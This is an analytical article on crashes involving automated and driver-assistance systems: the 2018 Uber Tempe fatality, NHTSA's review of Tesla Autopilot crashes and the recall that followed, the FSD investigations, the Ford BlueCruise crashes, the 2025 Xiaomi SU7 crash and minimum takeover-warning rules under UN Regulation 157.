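An attentive safety driver would still have had to realise that the car was not going to brake. If the car normally braked at a comfortable 3 m/s², it would have started about 64 m from Herzberg. A driver who suspected nothing until that point would have had 2.2 seconds left to start braking, and one who started half a second too late would have hit her at about 30 mph. The NTSB's finding that an attentive person would "likely" have had enough time still seems right, but there would have been little time to spare.

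The actual safety driver looked up about one second before the impact, just too late to stop the car. She began to steer roughly a second later, which is a fast response to an unexpected emergency.

The second of suppressed braking was also little use as a safeguard for a human driver. It began 1.2 seconds before the impact, and full braking had to begin about 1.1 seconds before the impact to prevent the crash. A driver could have braked in time only if they were already reacting when the software recognised the emergency.

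### Nobody checked the cameras

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her own phone, which she had placed low in the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

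Complacency from earlier trips explains the operator's inattention better than the limits of human vigilance do, because she had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Vigilance limits explain only part of it, since she had put the phone in place about 15 minutes before the drive started. She could still respond to a signal. When an alert earlier in the same trip indicated that the system was disengaging, she took control within 3 seconds.

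Uber had rules against what the safety driver was doing. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, safety drivers had to "hover" over the steering wheel and brake pedal at all times, and a poster next to their lounge in Tempe reminded them not to use phones in the driver's seat. Handling a phone while operating a test car was in the most serious class of offence, punishable by dismissal.

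Each car also had a camera pointed at the safety driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber told the NTSB that managers made random spot checks, then conceded that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible offence. It could not document how often they happened, because it kept a record only when a check found something.

From April 2017 to February 2018, these checks identified 18 people who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so half received a lighter penalty than the written one. Calculating a violation rate would require knowing how many recordings the managers watched. The cases show that Uber knew about the problem before the crash and that the cameras could reveal it.

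Checking a small sample of footage might have been enough to detect a distracted safety driver. The driver looked down nearly eight times a minute towards the end of the trip, so any minute of that footage would have shown the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed her recordings. Her file contained no disciplinary action, and she had earned a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. It is unknown whether she had watched television on earlier shifts, but Uber had no reliable way of finding out if she had.

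Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted the car's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a tablet that one person could operate and removed the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB considered this a loss of protection, because it removed a colleague who might have noticed a hazard and whose presence was a reminder to do the job properly. The reminder was probably the greater benefit, since a person typing notes may well miss a pedestrian, but few people would watch television for half an hour next to a colleague. Uber also relied on employees to report each other's offences, and an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to do so.

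### How the blame was divided

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its staff and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

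Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability about a year after the crash, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2020 they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

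*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the Tempe crash to introduce a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its designers. One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early press coverage blamed operators whose control room had given them misleading information.

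The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Nothing misled Vasquez about the road ahead, and she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could probably have prevented the crash by looking up a few seconds earlier. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) accepts that she was negligent but objects to her alone carrying criminal liability when the engineering failures were also well documented. *What's my role?* (2024) adds that failings by others had increased the burden of risk on her. These arguments seem stronger to me than the claim that she had too little control.

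In three experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as human drivers in similar roles. Research reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) links higher levels of automation to less blame for humans, partly because people see those humans as having less control. The lopsided outcome in Tempe may therefore owe more to criminal law than to public opinion, since criminal law can deal more easily with one person who broke a clear rule than with a long series of company decisions.

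The contributing factors were the more useful part of the analysis for preventing another crash. If investigators had considered only the operator's phone use, they would have recommended banning phones, which Uber had already done.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again on 20 December 2018. In between, it commissioned an internal and an external review, and NTSB investigators told it about problems as they found them. By the time testing resumed, it had changed the software, the car and the supervision:

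| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| One second of suppressed braking in an emergency | No suppression |
| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | Hard braking even if it only softens the impact |
| Braking builds up at 5 m/s³ at most | Braking builds up at up to 20 m/s³ |
| A new classification erases an object's earlier positions | The software keeps all earlier positions |
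| No prediction that a pedestrian intends to cross mid-block | Jaywalking is a possible goal |
| Volvo's emergency braking switches off in automated mode | Volvo's emergency braking stays on |
| One safety driver | Two, with the second as an additional lookout |
| Managers rarely review the recordings | A camera detects when the safety driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor |

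Removing the pause would have done little without the faster build-up. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency, which left 1.2 seconds before impact. Under the old build-up limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach their 7 m/s² maximum. Braking at once under those limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the new build-up rate and the same maximum, the impact speed would have been just over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

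Keeping Volvo's braking system on has the best independent support. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk at different speeds and angles. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the 20 cases the car avoided her because it slowed enough to give her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The model assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

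The same simulation suggests that a warning alone would have been less effective. Volvo's system would have alerted the safety driver 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving her about 1.4 seconds to start braking. She had needed 3 seconds to respond to the alert earlier in the trip, though nothing was urgent then.

The new attention monitor fixes the most obvious weakness in the old arrangement, which depended on a manager deciding to watch a recording. Its chime would have sounded several times in the last three minutes of the Tempe trip, when seven of Vasquez's glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The monitor cannot detect a person who looks at the road without taking it in. To reduce that problem, Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2.

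Changes outside Uber were slower. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company that tests automated cars and to assess these reports. Filing was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had filed a report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Arizona to examine applications before allowing tests. The state had set up an oversight committee in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it met only twice. The NTSB noted that Arizona still had no approval process by November 2019.

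### What a replay can prove

To check its repairs, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

This test is necessary because a system that failed it would have been unfit for the road. Passing it is also good evidence that the new software could handle this particular scene, because the input came from real sensors on the night of the crash rather than an idealised model.

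The replay is much weaker evidence about which repair worked. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the new version contained "other changes" besides the repairs, and that Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash. Better recognition of pedestrians might have been enough by itself. Uber could have checked by adding the changes one at a time and repeating the replay after each, but the report mentions no such test.

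A car travelling at 44 mph that starts braking 4 seconds before impact needs only about 2.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is gentle braking. The replay therefore did not test the removal of action suppression, the faster build-up of braking or Volvo's system, all of which matter when the software recognises a hazard late.

The engineers also knew in advance what the software should do. Software can pass a test on one known crash because it has improved in general or because its developers have adjusted it to that case. Varying the pedestrian's speed, clothing and angle would help to distinguish between these explanations. Volvo varied the speed and angle. Replaying a real hazard also cannot reveal false alarms, which were the reason Uber suppressed the braking. They appear only in long stretches of driving without hazards.

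Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it resumed testing, but it had made the task much easier. Its cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh. A car's braking distance at 25 mph is only about a third of its braking distance at 44 mph, so it needs to make far fewer emergency stops. The low speed limit probably did more to protect pedestrians than any of the software changes, but it also meant that the tests provided little evidence about those changes.

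Uber had one such crash in about 50,000 trips on the Tempe route. A single crash is a poor basis for a rate, but if the true rate was one in 50,000, Uber would have needed about 150,000 trips without a similar crash, or 1.7 million miles on the same kind of road, to be 95% confident that the repaired system did better. One car circling the Pittsburgh loop at 25 mph would take more than seven years of non-stop driving to cover that distance, and in much easier conditions. The cars were still restricted to the loop when the NTSB published its findings in November 2019. Uber announced the sale of the division to Aurora, another developer of automated cars, the following year, according to BusinessLIVE. Uber therefore probably never drove the repaired system far enough to find out whether the failure would return.

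## Tesla Autopilot: the US regulator's review of 956 crashes

Ordinary owners who use Tesla's Autopilot have much the same job as the paid safety driver in Tempe, who failed to watch an experimental car. Autopilot is in more than two million cars in the United States. It is a Level 2 system with two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps the car at a set speed or at a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps it in its lane.

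NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It soon widened the investigation to other kinds of Autopilot crash. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was at least alleged to be on.

### How NHTSA sorted the crashes

The review had two parts, which NHTSA describes in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The first covered 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022. Investigators studied the cars' data logs, video from their cameras, and data from event data recorders, which store a car's speed, braking and steering just before an impact. The second part covered 510 crashes that Tesla reported over the following year under a federal reporting order. NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts of these crashes and had video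 and logs for only some.

| Group | First part | Second part | Total | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
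| Full Self-Driving Beta | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and excluded the other 489. The excluded crashes include 75 involving Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of a more capable Tesla system that is now under separate investigations.

Reaction time mattered least in the loss-of-traction crashes because the car slid out of its lane almost immediately, usually on a wet road. The driver's real chance to prevent the crash was to avoid using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla advised against.

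### Time available and time used

In 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the first part, NHTSA could measure how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The last column of the table below applies the reaction-time formula from the first section to a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 65 mph and braking hard at 7 m/s². NHTSA did not publish speeds for these groups, so that column is only an illustration.

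| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share | Usable reaction time at 65 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% | 7.9 s or more |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% | 2.9 to 7.9 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% | 0 to 2.9 s |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% | None |

In more than half of these crashes, the hazard was in view for at least 5 seconds. At 65 mph, that gives the driver at least 2.9 seconds to start braking, and people in urgent laboratory takeovers needed about 2.15 seconds on average. But if the driver first waits for the car to brake, even a hazard in view for 10 seconds leaves only about 2.8 seconds, as in the first section's example.

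Few drivers used the time they had. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. These groups must overlap, so at least 60% of the drivers neither braked nor steered before the final second. A driver travelling at 65 mph who starts braking hard one second away from a stopped vehicle still hits it at about 47 mph.

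NHTSA did not report how drivers' responses varied with how long the hazard had been visible. If braking late or not at all was equally common however long that was, then in about 44% of the frontal crashes the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds and the driver still braked late or not at all. Adding a fifth of the crashes in the 2-to-5-second group brings the share above half. Most of these drivers therefore probably had time to act and did not use it.

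In its closing statement, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA claims that an attentive driver would have had adequate time to avoid or mitigate all 211 frontal crashes, but it had measured the time in only 109 of them. The word "mitigate" makes the claim easier to defend, because even very late braking reduces the force of an impact.

In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA analysed sixteen crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes. Where there was video, the scene was in view for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although the cars had registered hands on the wheel in all eleven. Nine of these drivers received no attention alert until the last minute before impact, if at all. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact,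 far too late for the driver to take over.

Most of these drivers were supervising properly by Tesla's standard at the time. They resemble the test-track drivers near Gothenburg who hit the obstacle with their hands on the wheel, although NHTSA's data cannot show how many of the Tesla drivers were looking at the road.

### Switching off the steering by accident

Autosteer resisted when a driver turned the wheel and switched off if the driver turned it hard enough, but the cruise control stayed on. A driver who steered a little too firmly could therefore end up in a car that held its speed but no longer steered itself, and might not notice the change.

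Of the 55 such crashes in the first part of the review, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. In that time, the driver had to notice that nobody was steering and correct the car's path. At 65 mph, a car pointing one degree away from its lane drifts sideways at about 0.5 m/s, so a car that starts in the middle of the lane crosses the line in under two seconds.

This failure depended on a design choice by Tesla. The other makers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested paused lane-centring when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. Tesla's approach also discouraged drivers from making small corrections, since each one could switch the feature off.

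### What a crash file leaves out

All of these figures come from crashes that drivers did not prevent. When a driver on Autopilot sees a stopped truck and brakes in time, nobody files a crash report. NHTSA's review therefore cannot show what share of Autopilot's errors drivers correct, which is the number needed to judge how well supervision works.

The same 211 frontal crashes could have occurred with very different levels of driver vigilance. If drivers catch 90% of the hazards that Autopilot misses, there were 2,110 such hazards. If they catch 99.9%, there were 211,000, which would mean a much worse Autopilot and much better drivers.

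Selection also inflates the figures for late braking. At 65 mph, a driver who brakes hard more than 2.1 seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle avoids it and does not appear in the crash data. Most drivers in the data are therefore bound to have reacted late. The 82% figure describes crashes and is weak evidence about Autopilot drivers in general.

The bias has the opposite effect on visibility, because hazards that stay in view for a long time are easier to avoid and so should be rare among crashes. Yet they made up more than half of the measured cases, which is better evidence of poor supervision than the late braking is.

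In its 2022 analysis, NHTSA had log data for 43 crashes of various kinds, and in 37 of them (86%) the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. This figure can't show whether holding the wheel helps unless it is compared with the share of all Autopilot drivers who do so. If 95% of them were holding the wheel at any given moment, 86% among the crashes would suggest that it helped. The data do show that many drivers passed Tesla's check without being ready to act.

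### Crashes per mile

A crash rate per mile avoids part of this problem, because it includes the driving in which nothing went wrong. Tesla publishes such rates and uses them to argue that its systems are safer than human driving. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's October 2026 figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Over twelve months, cars using the system travelled 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, meaning crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint.

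| Driving | Miles per major collision |
| --- | --- |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 |

NHTSA had already objected to Tesla's use of such data in the Autopilot investigation. A crashed car can send data to Tesla only if it has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and Tesla largely received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed, including severe ones.

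The objection is strongest against claims about how often these cars crash in total. It is weaker against a ratio, because counting only airbag crashes doesn't distort the ratio if both sides count them equally well. The choice of comparison matters more, since Tesla's advantage falls from ninefold to threefold when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking. Some of the remaining gap may come from drivers using the system on easier roads and switching it off in difficult conditions.

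Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was active in the five seconds before the crash. This is a sensible precaution against blaming drivers who grab the wheel at the last moment, but the window may be too short. It could have left out as many as 12 of the 55 override crashes. NHTSA used 30 seconds for its later data requests.

Even a perfectly accurate crash rate would measure the car and the driver together. It could show that the combination is safe, but not whether that is because the software rarely makes mistakes or because the driver usually catches them.

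Differences in reporting also make it unfair to compare raw crash counts between carmakers. Tesla's telemetry is incomplete, but most competitors relied on customers to report crashes. NHTSA accepted this limitation and based its defect finding on the circumstances of the crashes, particularly how avoidable they were.

### The recall and the investigation of the recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. In a recall, the maker formally declares a safety defect and its remedy, in this case a software update. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

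NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer is off | An optional setting makes a steering override switch off the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
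| Drivers repeatedly ignore the road | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

All five changes act on the driver, and none makes the car better at detecting a stopped vehicle. The suspensions would probably have affected few of the drivers who crashed at emergency scenes, because most of them had satisfied the old checks. To affect such drivers, the update had to make the checks better at recognising inattention.

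NHTSA doubted that Tesla's recall, a software update, was an adequate remedy. On the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened a new one, called a recall query, to examine this. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of traction and five involved an accidental override. Its test centre also tested an updated car with the cabin camera covered and found no difference from the old software in when the warnings began.

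On cars already on the road, the first change on the list was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and drivers could reverse it, even while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new checks after releasing them. It had issued separate updates to prevent loss-of-traction crashes and crashes in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall.

The remedy did not eliminate the problem, since 20 crashes occurred in the four and a half months after the recall. That is between four and five a month, compared with about 18 a month in the last year of the review, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. These figures are not enough to tell whether the remedy worked, because the update reached cars gradually, some reports arrive late, and NHTSA called its post-recall count preliminary.

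NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and for the number of attention warnings. With those figures it could compare crash rates instead of crash counts, but it would still have to allow for the separate updates that changed the cars at about the same time.

By December 2026, NHTSA appears to have published no result from its recall query into whether the remedy worked. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, from that autumn, lists the query's opening but no result. Tesla had meanwhile installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

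### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, follows a route through city streets, changes lanes and parks. As with Autopilot, the driver must watch the road at all times. The two are different products, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

One NHTSA investigation of FSD concerns how much warning drivers get. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, and FSD includes software that should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and then alert the driver. NHTSA began examining this in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation in March 2026, when it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had not recognised the poor visibility or had given no alert until immediately before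 impact. An alert that late is no use to a driver relying on it. Early warning matters more than usual in fog because fog also hides the hazard from the driver.

Tesla's analysis of these incidents was slow and incomplete. Tesla began developing an improved version of the detection software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By its own assessment, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that those three would not have occurred, which is a stronger claim than NHTSA's. The new version would probably have made no difference to the other six.

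In March 2026, NHTSA also did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla had been unable to identify FSD crashes consistently because of limits in how it labelled its data, so it could not learn much from the crashes it missed. NHTSA suspects that Tesla reported too few FSD crashes for part of the period.

A second investigation, from October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

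The kind of crash that started the Autopilot investigation may have happened again. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators had not yet confirmed that FSD was active.

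Public records often contain too little detail to reconstruct the last few seconds before a crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on but redacted the details. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem with federal records. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

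"Engaged" also does not mean that the software caused the crash. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and says it improves the "critical intervention rate" 25-fold. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given a baseline for the comparison. Even if critical errors are 25 times rarer, crashes may fall by less than that, because driver complacency is likely to offset some of the gain.

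### Whether cameras make drivers react sooner

Since 2024, Tesla has mainly used a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes, rather than hands on the wheel, to check that drivers are paying attention. A camera could shorten the longest delays by getting drivers to look up before a hazard appears. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Tesla drivers' reaction times before and after the change, so the best evidence is indirect and comes from another carmaker.

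Ford's BlueCruise is a hands-free Level 2 system that monitors the driver by camera. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB examined two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph at night, killing three people. The Fords recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact. In both cases, the driver of the vehicle ahead had swerved around the stationary cars moments earlier.

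In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen. Each brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away most of the time without triggering it. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

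Two crashes cannot show that camera monitoring fails in general, and NHTSA's file cannot show how often supervision succeeds, because both cover only crashes. The two crashes did reveal faults that engineers could correct, for example by adding up glances over a longer period. The NTSB wants US performance requirements for these systems and notes that European and American safety-rating programmes already apply stricter tests.

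Tesla's latest Full Self-Driving release, version 15, makes the driver-monitoring camera work more often with hats and sunglasses, which could previously defeat it. But the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) also list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles", which relaxes the checks for the drivers who will have the least time to react.

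## The Xiaomi SU7 crash of 2025 and rules on warning time

In the two Ford crashes, neither the car nor the driver braked. In a crash in China a year later, the driver took over about a second after the car warned of an obstacle, but the car still hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h. The car, a Xiaomi SU7, was travelling at night on an expressway near Tongling in Anhui province, using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's Level 2 system for following a route on motorways. Roadworks ahead had diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car caught fire after the impact, and the three university students in it died.

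### The published log

Xiaomi published a summary of the car's log on 1 April 2025, three days after the crash. The main entries, as 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, reproduce them, are these:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22:27:17 | The driver switches on NOA at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning. The car begins to slow |
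| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, with the wheel 22° to the left and the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1° to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | The car triggers an automatic emergency call |

An Agence France-Presse report in Daily Sabah (2025) gives the same speed of 116 km/h before the crash, and TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* gives both that speed and the 97 km/h at impact. Both reports took their figures from Xiaomi's statement, so they confirm what the company announced but are not independent measurements. Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025) reports that Xiaomi gave the driving and system data to the police.

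The log rounds times to whole seconds and gives only a range for the impact, so the interval between warning and impact can only be narrowed to roughly 2 to 4 seconds. 孙 and 张 put it at about 2 seconds. Zhu Xichan, a professor of vehicle safety at Tongji University, estimated 2 to 3 seconds in *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper report. According to the same report, the car was about 64 metres from the obstacle when the warning came. That figure may not be independent evidence. A car at 116 km/h travels about 64 metres in 2 seconds, so someone could have calculated it from the log.

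### Whether any driver could have stopped

Taking the 64 metres at face value, the reaction-time formula from the first section, t = D/v − v/(2a), gives a negative answer for hard braking on a dry road:

- D = 64 m
- v = 116 km/h = 32.2 m/s
- a = 7 m/s²
- t = 1.99 − 2.30 ≈ −0.3 seconds

Even a driver who braked hard at the instant of the warning would have hit the barrier, because stopping from that speed takes 74 metres. With even harder braking of 9 m/s², about what police measured on the road in Tempe, the driver would have had only 0.2 seconds to react, which is too short for anyone.

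If the 64 metres is wrong, the answer depends on where in the range the impact fell. The table below estimates the distance from the average of the two published speeds. The formula assumes the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes. The SU7 had started to slow by itself, so the last column assumes it was braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² during the driver's reaction.

| Warning to impact | Distance at warning | Usable reaction time, constant speed | Usable reaction time, car already slowing |
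| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 59 m | None | None |
| 3 s | 89 m | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 4 s | 118 m | 1.4 s | 2.7 s |

Only the longest interval would have given an ordinary driver a real chance. In laboratory tests of urgent takeovers, people needed 2.15 seconds on average to take control, and this driver needed about one second. If the interval was 2 or 3 seconds, as the Chinese reports assume, practically nobody could have stopped after the warning.

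Zhu noted that the driver pressed the brake pedal only about 30% of the way, and thought this might not have been the best response. Full braking would have helped, but the car would still have hit the barrier. If the warning came at 64 metres and the driver had braked at 7 m/s² one second later, the impact speed would have been between 70 and 90 km/h, depending on how much the car had already slowed. The driver was steering and braking at once, with little time to choose between them.

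Steering alone was not much more likely to prevent the collision. With about one second left after the takeover, a sharp sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² would have moved the car 2.5 metres, less than the width of a lane. That might have been enough to miss the end of a barrier, but not to get around one that blocked the whole lane.

A driver could still have avoided the crash by acting before the warning. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², the car needed 173 metres to stop, so a driver watching the road could have noticed at that distance that it was not slowing. The driver would then have had about 3 seconds to start braking hard, provided the barrier or the roadworks signs were visible from there at night. The published log contains no video or sight distances and does not record where the driver was looking in the last seconds. The distraction alert came 16 minutes before the crash and the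 prompt to hold the wheel nearly 8 minutes before it, so both are weak evidence about the driver's attention at the end.

The car also had automatic emergency braking, which did not trigger. It was the standard SU7, which has no lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar might have detected the barrier earlier, but there is no public test of a lidar-equipped SU7 in the same situation.

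### The recall

Shen reported at the time that the authorities in Tongling had set up a special team to investigate. By December 2026 they appear to have published no findings. The public in China usually has no access to accident reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. Anyone outside the investigation therefore has to rely on the summary that the manufacturer chose to release. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB published the software's decisions, timed to a tenth of a second.

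On 19 September 2025, six months after the crash, China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard SU7s. The recall notice is the closest thing to an official explanation of the crash. According to the translation in TAIBO's *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025), these cars may have "insufficient recognition, warning, or handling of extreme special scenarios" when NOA is on, and the risk of a collision rises if the driver does not intervene in time. The notice doesn't mention the Tongling crash, but *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) and other news reports connected the two.

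This recall went further than Tesla's, which changed how the car supervises the driver, in that Xiaomi's defect notice concerns what the car recognises and how it responds. That is the right problem to address after a crash in which the driver reacted quickly. But the notice describes the remedy only as a free software upgrade, without explaining what the new software does or how far ahead it detects a barrier. The recall covers cars built up to 30 August 2025, so Xiaomi was still building cars with the defect five months after the crash.

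No public figures show whether the update worked. Another fatal SU7 crash, in Chengdu in October 2025, doesn't look like the same failure. Police suspected the driver was drunk and recorded a speed of 167 km/h, and the findings reported in the press concerned door handles that failed after the impact.

### A minimum warning in law

Regulators could prevent such late warnings by requiring cars to give people more time. The best-known rule of this kind, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), applies to Level 3 systems, so it would not have covered the SU7. It governs automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

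When the system meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request, and keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop. The commonly cited minimum wait before this manoeuvre is 10 seconds. All but the slowest drivers in laboratory experiments would have reacted by then. The system must also switch off any film or game on the car's own screens as soon as it issues the request, but this does not stop the driver from using a handheld phone.

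The wait has two exceptions. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. If a collision is imminent, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre to avoid it or reduce its force. Under the regulation, a collision is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. For a car approaching a fixed barrier at 116 km/h, that point is 104 metres from it. The SU7 issued its warning at 64 metres, by which point a Level 3 car would already have had to be braking hard.

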